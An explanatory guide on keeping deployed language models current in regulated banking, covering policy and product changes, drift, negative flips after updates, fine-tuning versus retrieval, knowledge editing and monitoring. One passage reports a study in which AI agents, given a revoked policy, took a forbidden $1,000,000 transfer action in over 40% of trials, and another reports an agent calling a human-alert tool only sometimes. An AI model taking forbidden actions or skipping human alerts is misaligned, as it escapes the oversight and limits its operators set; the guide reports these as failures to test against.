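# Keeping deployed language models current in regulated industries: when to update, how to test and how to control the change

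## What goes out of date in a deployed language model

A large language model is a program that generates text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a vast body of writing well. The weights stop changing when training ends, so a deployed model, meaning one that does daily work for a firm's staff or customers, reflects the world as its training examples described it. Meanwhile, the firm keeps rewriting policies, repricing products and facing new kinds of crime. Staleness is the gap between what the model does and what current rules, products or fraud patterns require.

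Firms can try to close that gap by updating the system, but this is harder for banks, insurers, hospital suppliers and drug makers than for most. They may have to show a regulator that the system works, and every update puts some of the earlier evidence in doubt.

A hypothetical British bank uses a language model to flag customer messages that suggest a scam in progress ("a man from your security team asked me to move my savings") and to draft replies that quote product terms such as fees, interest rates and deposit protection. How well it flags scams depends on the methods criminals are using, and how well it drafts replies depends on what the bank sells and what the law guarantees.

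### The parts of the system

The bank started from a base model, a general-purpose model that a firm either rents from a supplier over the internet or downloads and runs on its own machines. The bank then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on the firm's own examples, in this case past messages that fraud staff had marked as scam or not scam. Fine-tuning either changes the base model's weights or adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the bank can swap or remove without changing the base model.

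The rest of the system sits outside the weights. The prompt is the standing text that goes into the model with each message, with instructions on tone, what to treat as suspicious and what never to promise. Retrieval is a search step. When a customer asks about deposit protection, software looks up the current product sheet and adds it to the model's input, so the model can copy the figure instead of recalling it. Ordinary code around the model applies fixed rules. It might block any reply containing an account number, or send every message about a large payment to a member of staff, regardless of the model's output.

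Each of these parts can change while the others stay the same, and a supplier has a similar stack. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates changes to a supplier's model, such as new weights or a numerical compression that makes it cheaper to run, from changes to the system around it, such as hidden prompts, safety filters and the routing that decides which model answers a request. Customers see only the combined behaviour of the model and that system. A bank that rents its base model therefore depends on its supplier's stack, which it does not control, as well as its own.

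The name that the bank's software uses to call the model therefore matters. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version that a firm can keep using until the supplier retires it. An alias is a name that the supplier points at whichever version it currently recommends. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, gives gpt-4o as an example of an alias and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 as a snapshot. It recommends naming the snapshot, recording it with every run, and moving to another only through change control, the procedure by which a firm proposes, assesses, tests, approves and records a change. All nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently stood for.

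### Four sources of staleness

**A policy is rewritten.** Suppose a bank treats a transaction as suspicious if it exceeds 5,000 units or comes from abroad, and then adopts a new rule that combines a lower threshold with a mismatched device and adds a list of blocked merchants. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026), which gives this example, calls the change rule-induced concept shift. The stored transactions are the same, but some of their labels are now wrong, and a model that learned from those labels goes on applying the old policy. If the only edit lowers a threshold from 5,000 to 3,000, the answer changes only for amounts between the two, but even a small change of wording can affect a large share of past cases. This kind of staleness is manageable because the bank wrote the new policy itself, so it knows what changed and when, and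 does not have to wait for errors to reveal the change.

**Product terms change.** On 18 November 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, confirmed that the limit on compensation for depositors whose bank fails would rise from £85,000 to £120,000 thirteen days later, on 1 December (Bank of England, *PRA confirms FSCS deposit limit to be increased to £120,000*, 2025). The old limit had applied since 2017, so it would have appeared throughout a bank's archive of letters and past replies. A third figure was also in circulation, because the authority had proposed £110,000 earlier in the year. A model that had learned the £85,000 limit during fine-tuning would have drafted a correct reply on 30 November and a wrong one the next day, and nothing in the customer's question would have revealed the error.

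**Fraudsters change tactics.** British banks distinguish unauthorised fraud, where a criminal makes the payment, from authorised push payment fraud, where the criminal tricks the customer into making it. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, shows how much the second kind has changed. In 2020 more than half of the losses came from redirection scams, in which the victim tries to pay a solicitor, for example, or follow the bank's instructions, but pays a criminal instead. By 2025 the share was just under a quarter, while losses from investment scams (£221.5 million), purchase scams (£118.1 million) and romance scams (£39.2 million) were the highest on record. Redirection scams also fell from 30% to 11% of cases, so they would be nearly three times as common in the training data of a detector built on 2020 cases as they were among cases in 2025.

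These figures lag behind what criminals are doing. Victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, as UK Finance points out, and many of the cases logged in 2025 began earlier. Trends also reverse. Unauthorised cases rose by 11% in 2025, but Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that they fell by 17% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while losses to authorised fraud rose another 22%.

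It is unclear how much a detector suffers when attackers change tactics. *AURA* (2026) describes a phishing-email detector and scores it on mail from each year between 2015 and 2025 using F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of attacks caught and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The score was highest for 2017 (0.979) and lowest for 2025 (0.925), which could reflect slow decay, but on a second collection of mail the scores dipped and then recovered. *PP3D* (2025) tests a browser tool that recognises manipulative web pages by their appearance. The tool showed hardly any decay. On campaigns collected well after training, it caught 97.8% of the scam pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Neither system reads messages to a bank, but both results are reason not to assume that a detector has gone stale merely because it is old.

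**The supplier changes the base model.** Abraham and Bucknall report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat in service while the model behind it changed over ten documented releases in nineteen months. A bank that called the model by that name would have had a different system each time without changing its own code. The bank's change control would probably have missed this because, according to *Recursive Governance* (2026), a supplier's release is not a change event inside the customer's institution and so does not trigger the customer's procedure. Reading release notes helps only a little, since they rarely disclose which behaviours a new version has lost, and developers tend to work out the effects afterwards, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). Naming a fixed snapshot postpones the problem until the supplier retires that snapshot.

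### Covariate shift and concept drift

The word "drift" covers two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs X, written P(X), changes, but the probability of each correct label Y given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input can now have a different right answer.

Fraud offers examples of both. Covariate shift occurs if the bank opens thousands of student accounts and its messages contain more slang and more questions about rent deposits, but the messages that signalled a scam before still do. Concept drift can affect card payments confirmed with the correct one-time passcode. The code was once good evidence that the customer was making the payment, but UK Finance reports that criminals now commonly talk victims into reading their codes out, then use them to make purchases or to register the card in a digital wallet. If the practice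 spreads, the same input carries a higher risk of fraud than it used to.

The distribution of a model's inputs can change on a large scale without concept drift, which is a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) split a public set of card transactions by time, using the earliest 60% for training and dividing the rest into four consecutive periods. In each period, between 54% and 70% of the 376 input features had a significantly different distribution from the training data. To look for concept drift, Ozechi trained a classifier to tell new transactions from old ones, then added the fraud labels to its inputs. The labels should have helped if the link between features and fraud had changed, but they made no detectable difference. A fraud classifier trained on the early data also did not perform significantly worse on the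 later periods.

Covariate shift can still do harm, however. In the same study, the F1 of an anomaly detector, which looks for unusual transactions without learning from fraud labels, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. Detectors retrained on later data scored 6% to 10% higher but declined too. Part of the fall may be due to a lower rate of fraud in the later periods, which by itself makes the task harder.

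Covariate shift and concept drift need different remedies. Under covariate shift the old labels are still correct, so analysts can give more weight to past examples that resemble today's inputs. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which deals with validating credit-risk models, describes this reweighting as the standard approach. When a model becomes worse at separating good borrowers from bad, analysts using the framework test whether a changed mix of customers explains the loss, then whether covariate shift does, and attribute the rest to the model itself. Reweighting does not fix concept drift, because some of the old labels are now wrong.

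A rewritten policy or a new deposit limit is a simple example of concept drift, because the right reply changes even though the customer's question can be word for word the same. New scams usually change both the messages customers send and the right replies. A supplier's update is neither kind of drift, since it changes the model while the messages and the right replies stay the same. A monitor that checks only incoming messages will not detect the update.

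### Why not update all the time?

Frequent retraining keeps the bank's model from going stale, but a new version can get worse at particular cases even if it is better on average. A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is called a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from two generations of Qwen, a family of models with downloadable weights. Average accuracy rose by about four points between them, but when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older model chose the blue whale, the test's correct answer, and the newer one chose the howler monkey. At the bank, a negative flip might be a fake call from the fraud department that last month's version caught and this month's version misses, even though this month's version catches more scams in total.

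Even a small change to a model can cause negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Xie, Lai and colleagues measured them in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), which they believed was the first study of the problem in language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, twice on the same data and changed only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting conditions. On four tasks, average accuracy moved by less than one point, yet between 2.3% and 4.2% of all test cases went from right to wrong. Replacing the model with a larger one raised accuracy on one of the tasks by 0.35 points but caused negative flips in 2.8% of cases, eight times the gain.

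Newer models still have this problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how successive models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. It found a loss rate of 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which is low by the study's standards. A different set of grading instructions gave much higher rates for nearly every model family. The damage from an update therefore depends on the firm's prompt as well as the model, so a firm cannot determine it from a supplier's published scores.

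Explanations of a model's decisions also go out of date when the model is updated. Ozechi tested whether the features that explained an old anomaly detector's decisions also explained those of a retrained one. They partly did, but consistently less well than fresh explanations. A bank that documents why its model flags certain cases should expect to rewrite that documentation after each retraining.

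The bank therefore risks error whether or not it updates the system. Staff have tested a frozen system and can explain it, but it becomes more wrong as the world changes. Frequent changes keep the system current, but then nobody has watched any one version for long. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calls the first problem learning debt, which is the distance between the model in service and a hypothetical one that had learned from every new observation as it arrived. Retraining reduces this debt, but it takes computing and staff time and may lead to a bad release. The right balance depends on the firm's own costs, and Katz offers no universal threshold.

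### What regulation adds

Regulation makes both errors more serious. The rules for banks and medical devices differ, but they share some requirements. People independent enough to object must review whether the model is fit for its stated use (validation), and the firm must keep the evidence. A named person must be accountable for the model. Some changes need approval before they go live, from a committee inside the firm or, for certain products, from the regulator.

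It is often unclear how large a change has to be before the old evidence no longer applies. Abraham and Bucknall complain that recent frameworks, including the European Union's, refer to "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a firm must evaluate again. *Recursive Governance* proposes a strict rule for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. When the supplier releases a new version, the firm suspends the affected agent until it passes a fresh validation, with no waiver in the first two risk tiers. Under this rule, the bank would have no scam detector during validation unless it had a substitute.

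Firms must also be able to reconstruct a past decision. Suppose a customer complains in March 2026 about a reply that gave the deposit limit as £85,000. That figure was right if the bank sent the reply on 28 November 2025 but wrong if it sent it on 2 December. To investigate, the bank needs the date, the model snapshot, the adapter and prompt versions, the product sheet that the search step supplied, and the fixed rules then in force. If the bank called its model by an alias, it may be unable to tell which snapshot produced the reply. Even a bank that recorded the snapshot's name has to trust its supplier, because none of the nine suppliers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its published safety tests.

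## Choosing what to retrain and what to keep outside the model

A bank whose model takes the deposit limit from a product sheet can correct the model's replies by editing one line. If the bank trained the limit into the model instead, it has to train, test and approve a new version. So before deciding how often to retrain, the bank should decide where to keep each thing that changes: in a fixed rule, the prompt, a document retrieved by search, an adapter, or the base model's weights.

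| Where it sits | Time to change | Main cost | Can staff trace an answer to its source? | How to reverse it | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule in code | Hours | Programmers' time | Yes, to the rule | Restore the old code | Cases the rule touches |
| Prompt | Minutes | Longer input with every message | Partly: the instruction is on file, but the model may not have followed it | Restore the old text | Everything the prompt governs |
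| Retrieved document | Minutes to hours | Upkeep of documents and search index | Yes, to a document and its version | Restore the old document and index | Questions about that document and similar ones |
| Adapter | Days to weeks | Labelled examples, training, testing | No | Swap the old adapter back in | The whole task |
| Base model's weights | Weeks to months | The same, with far more computing | No | Reload the old weights, if the bank has them | Every task that uses the model |

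The times are rough and exclude approval, which can take longer than the change itself. Training an adapter takes much less compute than training the full weights, but it doesn't reduce the labelling or testing needed. The usual kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), cuts the number of trainable weights by two to three orders of magnitude, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

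Fixed rules are the most predictable option, but they only work for tasks that someone can spell out, such as sending any payment above 3,000 to a member of staff. The bank wanted a language model for tasks that are hard to write as code, such as noticing when a customer sounds as if a criminal is coaching them.

### Teaching a model new facts

Fine-tuning a model on a new product handbook so that it can answer from memory may affect the facts it already has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this effect. They asked Google's PaLM 2 each trivia question many times and labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

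The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, it began to hallucinate, which here means giving wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. A simple equation fitted the test accuracy (in percent) well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of training examples that were known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that were unknown and learned)

Learning a new fact therefore reduced accuracy about as much as learning a known one improved it. When every training example was new, accuracy on the best-known facts was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% if it continued until the model had learned all the examples. Stopping early avoided this loss mainly because the model had not yet learned most of the new facts, so it does not help a bank that needs the model to learn them.

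Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on newer open models and partly revised the conclusion. As their model learned new facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. When they penalised the model for drifting from an earlier copy's answers, the fall shrank to about 2 points and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts without much damage, but only with the right method. LoRA and similar methods left accuracy on known facts at 78% to 84%, compared with 91% for the penalty.

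Forgetting depended more on how similar the new facts were to old ones than on how many new facts there were. Training on invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", led the model to make mistakes about real cities like Milan, while training on up to a million facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues did not test product terms, but a bank's savings accounts tend to have similar names and features, so training on them seems likely to cause similar mistakes. A new product line may be worse, because *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found more hallucination when everything the model learned about one type of subject was new.

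Fine-tuning has also worked less well than giving the model the text. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 910 multiple-choice questions about events after their training data ended. One of the models, Mistral 7B, scored 48.1% unaided and 87.5% when it could look up the relevant Wikipedia passages. Fine-tuning it on the same passages raised its score only to 50.4%, or 58.8% with ten paraphrases of each passage.

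Fine-tuning did better in a more recent experiment. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used questions about events of 2024 that required combining several facts. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% unaided, 32.0% after training on raw text, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after training on question-and-answer pairs. However, those pairs came from the same event descriptions as the test questions, and the fine-tuned model only had to pick one of four options. The result suggests that a firm can teach a model facts if it writes enough questions about them. It does not show that the model could then draft a correct letter, and the firm would have to write new questions whenever the terms changed.

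Fine-tuning is better suited to skills than to facts. In one experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between words. The model learned the question-answering format, scoring 94.6% on known facts in the training set, but picked up only 1% of the new facts. A format or a habit of judgement draws on what the model can already do, and the same few thousand examples stay useful for years if the task stays the same. A fact with an expiry date doesn't build on existing abilities in this way, and its training examples go out of date. The weights also hold no record of when the £85,000 deposit limit stopped applying, so the bank would have to train the model to stop giving the old figure as well as teach it the new one.

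One skill worth training is the use of documents, which still hold the facts themselves. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Lawton, Samuel and colleagues at the American bank Capital One (2025), compares ways of fine-tuning both the search model and the model that writes the answer. All of them improved answers by about the same amount, so a firm can choose the cheapest.

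### Editing a single fact in the weights

If only one figure has changed, could the bank change just the weights that store it? Most methods of knowledge editing try to do this by treating part of the network as a lookup table. A matrix of weights, W₀, turns a key (a list of numbers standing for the subject, say "deposit limit") into a value that steers the model towards an answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the problem as finding the change Δ that minimises

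λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Here K and V are the keys and values of the facts to edit, and K₀ and V₀ are those of existing knowledge that the edit should not change. The two λs set the weight of each aim.

Problems arise when edits are made one after another, as they would be at a bank, because each edit slightly disturbs other knowledge and the next one starts from the disturbed matrix. Liu and colleagues proved limits on how far the weights can grow. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but only with the logarithm of that number if the method takes them into account. Their own method recomputes what a single joint edit of the original weights would have produced, and its limit stays constant.

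Two well-known knowledge editors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed within 2,000 successive edits and damaged the model's general language ability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that such damage occurs because general ability depends on a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, and repeated edits disrupt them. However, *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports editors that remain stable over 20,000 edits because they normalise each update.

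A model that stays stable after many edits may still not be useful. After 10,000 edits with Liu and colleagues' method, a Qwen model gave the new answer to 91.3% of the original questions on one test set but to only 49.0% of paraphrased ones. On another set, it gave the new answer to 84.5% of paraphrased questions. This matters because customers ask questions in their own words. Published success rates can also overstate how well editing works. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote. When the model had to write answers unaided, success fell from about 96% to 38.5%, and to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits. These figures predate the newest editing methods, but *WikiBigEdit* (2025), which compared editing with retrieval on a large stream of real factual updates, found retrieval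 far more accurate, at a higher running cost. A bank that already has a product sheet therefore gains little from editing the model's weights.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Facts are fairly easy to keep outside the model. Judgements are harder, because a conventional classifier learns a policy from thousands of examples that staff have labelled, so a new policy means relabelling and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models that instead take a written policy and a message together, reason about how the policy applies to the message, and return a verdict, so a firm can change the policy by editing its text.

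This flexibility comes with some loss of accuracy. OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as right only if it was right under all of them. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. Both scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking, a much bigger general model (43.2%), and well above the model the larger one was built from (32.5%). But OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, though it gives no figures. Reading a policy is also slow and takes a lot of computing. In some of its launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of all computing for this kind of safety reasoning, and in some areas it uses small trained classifiers to decide which content needs it.

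Models have particular trouble with policies that contain exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 3,000 written policies of about twenty rules each and asked which rules a conversation had broken. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%. Asking it about one rule at a time raised the 2.0% to 42.3%, but this takes many more calls to the model. The test is stricter than most banks need, since a typical conversation broke about six rules and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The results still suggest that a bank should split a complicated policy into separate questions before giving it to a model of this kind.

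Fine-tuning a policy reader on a firm's own cases may make it more accurate but less responsive to policy changes. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took messages that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and checked whether models changed their verdict to "safe", as they should. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a larger model fine-tuned to apply written policies, changed its verdict only 36% of the time. Li and colleagues trained their own model on a different list of rules in every example, so that it could not memorise any one list.

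Checking against policies is getting faster. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies as a tree, so its model first finds the relevant branch and then applies only the policies in that branch. For software agents, a separate permission check in the same system cut review time per task from 4.80 seconds with a fine-tuned judge to 1.33 seconds.

### How retrieval goes wrong

When facts are kept in documents, the model's answers depend on the search finding the right ones. Search tools typically rank passages by how closely their meaning matches the question, but a close match can easily be out of date. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a policy changes a deadline from 30 days to 60, both versions match a customer's question almost equally well. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a search for a question about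 version 2.0 of a piece of software returned the pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 first and ranked the right page last of seven. Filtering by version before searching improved accuracy by 21 to 47 points over ordinary search.

Giving a model an outdated document can be worse than giving it none. In *HoH* (2025), models that received only outdated passages gave confident wrong answers and did more harm than when they had no relevant passage. Adding an outdated passage to a current one also reduced accuracy considerably.

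Marking an old policy as revoked may not stop an agent from following it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems that store information for AI agents, loading each with a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000 and the new one forbade it. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. The agents then took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials. In the standard set-up, the "revoked" label stays in the database and the model receives only the policy text, so it cannot tell which version is in force.

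A model can also follow what it learned in training over the right document. Ovadia and colleagues' results are tentative evidence of this. Mistral 7B scored 87.5% with retrieval alone but 81.0% with retrieval after fine-tuning on the same passages, and Llama 2 fell from 58.5% to 32.6%. They did not isolate the cause, and the fine-tuning may have weakened the models' general ability to read. Even so, a bank that fine-tunes on old replies that give the outdated figure of £85,000 should at least check that its model copies the current £120,000 from the product sheet.

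Finally, a model can have every document it needs and still fail. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 97 customer-service tasks, such as replacing a lost card, at a simulated bank with 698 documents on products and procedures. The best agent completed 25.5% of them. With the necessary documents placed directly in the prompt, the best score was still only 39.7%, so better search alone would leave most of these tasks unfinished. These results are for models from early 2026, though *Learning on the Job* (2026) still cited similar figures that July. The tasks are much harder than quoting a fee, since each needs almost 19 documents on average and ends in changes to a database.

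### Controlling changes to prompts and documents

Li and colleagues' results are a good argument for putting changes to prompts and documents through change control, even though staff can make them in minutes. When they only reordered the rules in a policy, DynaGuard's accuracy dropped from 81.7% to 74.2%. The average accuracy of Qwen3-4B with reasoning barely changed, but its verdicts on individual cases agreed only 89% of the time across orderings. A bank that reorders the rules in its prompt can therefore cause negative flips without changing the model or any rule.

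Changing the index carries a similar risk, since a new document can push an old but still valid one down the ranking. The bank should give each prompt and index a version number, record who approved it, and rerun a fixed set of questions before each new version goes live. *ContextNest* (2026) has a useful design for such a test. It pairs each of six documents with an outdated version that differs on five specific facts, then asks 30 questions, each of which depends on one of those facts. Any answer based on an outdated version shows that the search is retrieving archived text.

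The amount of testing can vary with the change. Correcting a fee in one product sheet requires a few test questions about that product and related ones. A new sentence in the prompt applies to every message, so it requires the full test set.

### Where the bank's contents belong

The hypothetical bank would use fixed rules to apply the payment threshold and the list of blocked merchants, and to keep account numbers out of replies. Another fixed rule would check that any deposit limit in a draft matches today's figure, which catches outdated figures whether they come from the index or from what the model learned in training.

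Fees, interest rates and the terms of deposit protection belong in retrieved documents. Each needs a start date and an end date, and the software should remove expired versions before the search begins. The bank still has to keep those versions in case it needs them to investigate a complaint, but it should store them outside the live index.

Besides its standing instructions, the prompt can hold temporary ones. When fraud staff identify a new scam, they can add a description of a few sentences that afternoon, long before they have enough labelled examples to train on. As these descriptions accumulate, each message takes more compute to process and the descriptions may interfere with one another, so the bank should remove each one once the adapter covers that scam.

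The adapter is trained on what nobody can fully write down, which here means how a customer sounds when a criminal is coaching them and how the bank's best staff phrase a difficult reply. Before training on past replies, the bank should replace the figures in them with blanks that are later filled from the product sheet, so that the adapter learns the phrasing but not the old limits. The bank should keep anything specific to it out of the base model's weights, so that it can change base models more easily later. It would still have to train a new adapter, and a supplier can withdraw fine-tuning altogether.

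Of all these contents, only the scam patterns in the adapter go out of date without anyone announcing a change.

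## Noticing that a model has gone out of date

Some changes come with a known date, as the new deposit limit did. Others first show up in customers' messages, or only once the bank has lost money. The bank can watch five signals, roughly from earliest to latest: a log of policy and product changes, shifts in the inputs, shifts in the outputs, corrections and complaints, and confirmed fraud. The early signals mostly show that something has changed, and the late ones that the system was wrong.

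### A change log with dated questions

The easiest monitor to maintain is a log of each policy or product change, the date it takes effect, and the documents, prompts and rules it touches. The log doesn't show whether the system reflects a change, so the bank can also write a few probe questions for each policy version, with an answer key that states the dates between which it applies.

One question might be "How much of my savings is protected if you go bust?" The correct answer in the key is £85,000 up to 30 November 2025 and £120,000 from 1 December. Software puts the question to the live system every morning. If nobody has updated the product sheet, the system fails the test on the morning of 1 December, before many customers have received a wrong answer. If the bank lowers its threshold for suspicious payments from 5,000 to 3,000, the probe should use a payment between the two, such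 as 4,000. Someone other than the person who maintains the product sheet should write the key, because if its answers are copied from an outdated sheet, the system will pass with wrong answers.

There is little published evidence on dated questions, and the closest comes from medicine. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested chatbots repeatedly on 12 scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answers in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes moved away from the medical guidelines, and only some models reflected the 2023 update. A newer model may not reflect the newer rules, so the bank should repeat its questions after every supplier update.

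Probe questions catch only changes that somebody has recorded. Nobody records a new scam before it starts, so the bank also has to monitor the messages.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Statistical tests compare numbers, so the bank first has to turn its messages into numbers. It can count words and links, or sort messages into topics and track each topic's share. It can also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces for each text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Embeddings can pick up a subject that nobody has created a topic for, but staff can't easily explain what a change in one of the numbers means. Topic shares are easier to explain, but they miss a new scam if the software files it under an old topic.

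The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two batches on one number, or feature, at a time. Suppose the bank tracks 20 features:

1. It takes 500 messages from the period in which staff validated the system, and 500 from this week.
2. For each feature and each possible value z, it calculates the share of old messages at or below z, written F_old(z), and the same share of new messages, F_new(z).
3. It finds the largest gap between the two, D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|. If 62% of the old messages but only 48% of the new ones have 40 words or fewer, and no other length separates the batches more, D is 0.14.
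4. It works out how often two batches from the same source would differ that much by chance. With 500 messages in each, a gap above about 0.086 would occur less than 5% of the time.
5. It corrects for the number of features. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the required gap to about 0.116. The gap of 0.14 still counts, but a gap of 0.10 no longer does.

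Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested this method in *Failing Loudly* on image collections they had altered in different ways. Despite the strict correction, it did about as well as tests that compare all features jointly. It worked best on the probabilities that an existing classifier gave to each label, so a bank can start with its scam detector's own scores. Using these probabilities, the test detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images, 65% with 500 and 79% with 10,000. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it detected 25%, 44% and 66%. These lower figures are the better guide for a new scam, which usually starts as a small share of messages, although text may behave differently from images.

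### Why input tests miss concept drift

An input test compares only the mix of messages, P(X), and does not check whether the right answers have changed. It would have found nothing on the day the deposit limit rose, and it can miss payments that a criminal makes with a passcode obtained from the customer.

Input tests also flag harmless changes. In Ozechi's card data, most features shifted without significantly harming the fraud classifier. Rabanser and colleagues found that photographs of objects from new angles were clearly different from the old ones but no harder to classify. They suggest training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old, then having people label the inputs it rates most likely to be new. If the original model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. With this method, the bank would read perhaps a few dozen messages before deciding whether to retrain.

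### Changes in the outputs

The bank should also track what the system produces, such as the share of messages it flags and the share of drafts the fixed rules block. It should break these figures down by customer group and type of scam, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. Katz gives a retail example in which total demand looks stable while the effect of a price promotion falls from 2.5 times normal sales to 1.6 times.

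If the outputs change, either the messages or the system has changed. The bank can tell which by regularly running a fixed set of stored messages through the system. If the answers to those messages change, the system has probably changed, and if the bank didn't change it, the supplier probably did. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* calls such unannounced changes by suppliers "service drift".

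First, however, the bank needs to know how much an unchanged system's answers vary. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. Any difference between them is noise, and the bank can treat a later difference as a real change only if it exceeds that noise.

The noise can be large. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports tests at IBM of five models on three financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition and 480 in all. The paper uses "drift" to mean variation between repeated runs, not change over time. The table gives the share of runs with identical output when the temperature setting, which controls randomness, was zero.

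| Model | Questions about annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen's consistency on the annual reports fell to 56.3% and Granite's to 87.5%, while both stayed at 100% on the other tasks. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work. But five models are too few to establish that size is the cause, and they cite research attributing most of this variation to how servers group requests, which engineers can fix. The measure is also strict, since a single changed character counts as a different output, and a model that gives the same output every time can still be wrong.

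An agent can reach the same decision through different steps. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) examined 2,957 runs on invented compliance and data-repair cases. On the data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. In one case it decided to quarantine a faulty record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a human in only one of them. Measured agreement also depends on the number of repeats. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time and eight runs only 43%, so a bank that moves from three repeats to eight will see agreement fall even though the model is the same.

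### How much hosted models change

Studies that retest a hosted model after some months often find changes larger than this noise. Kaplan cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found large changes on several tasks, while repeated answers from the same version disagreed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Those versions were openly different, but another study he cites tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

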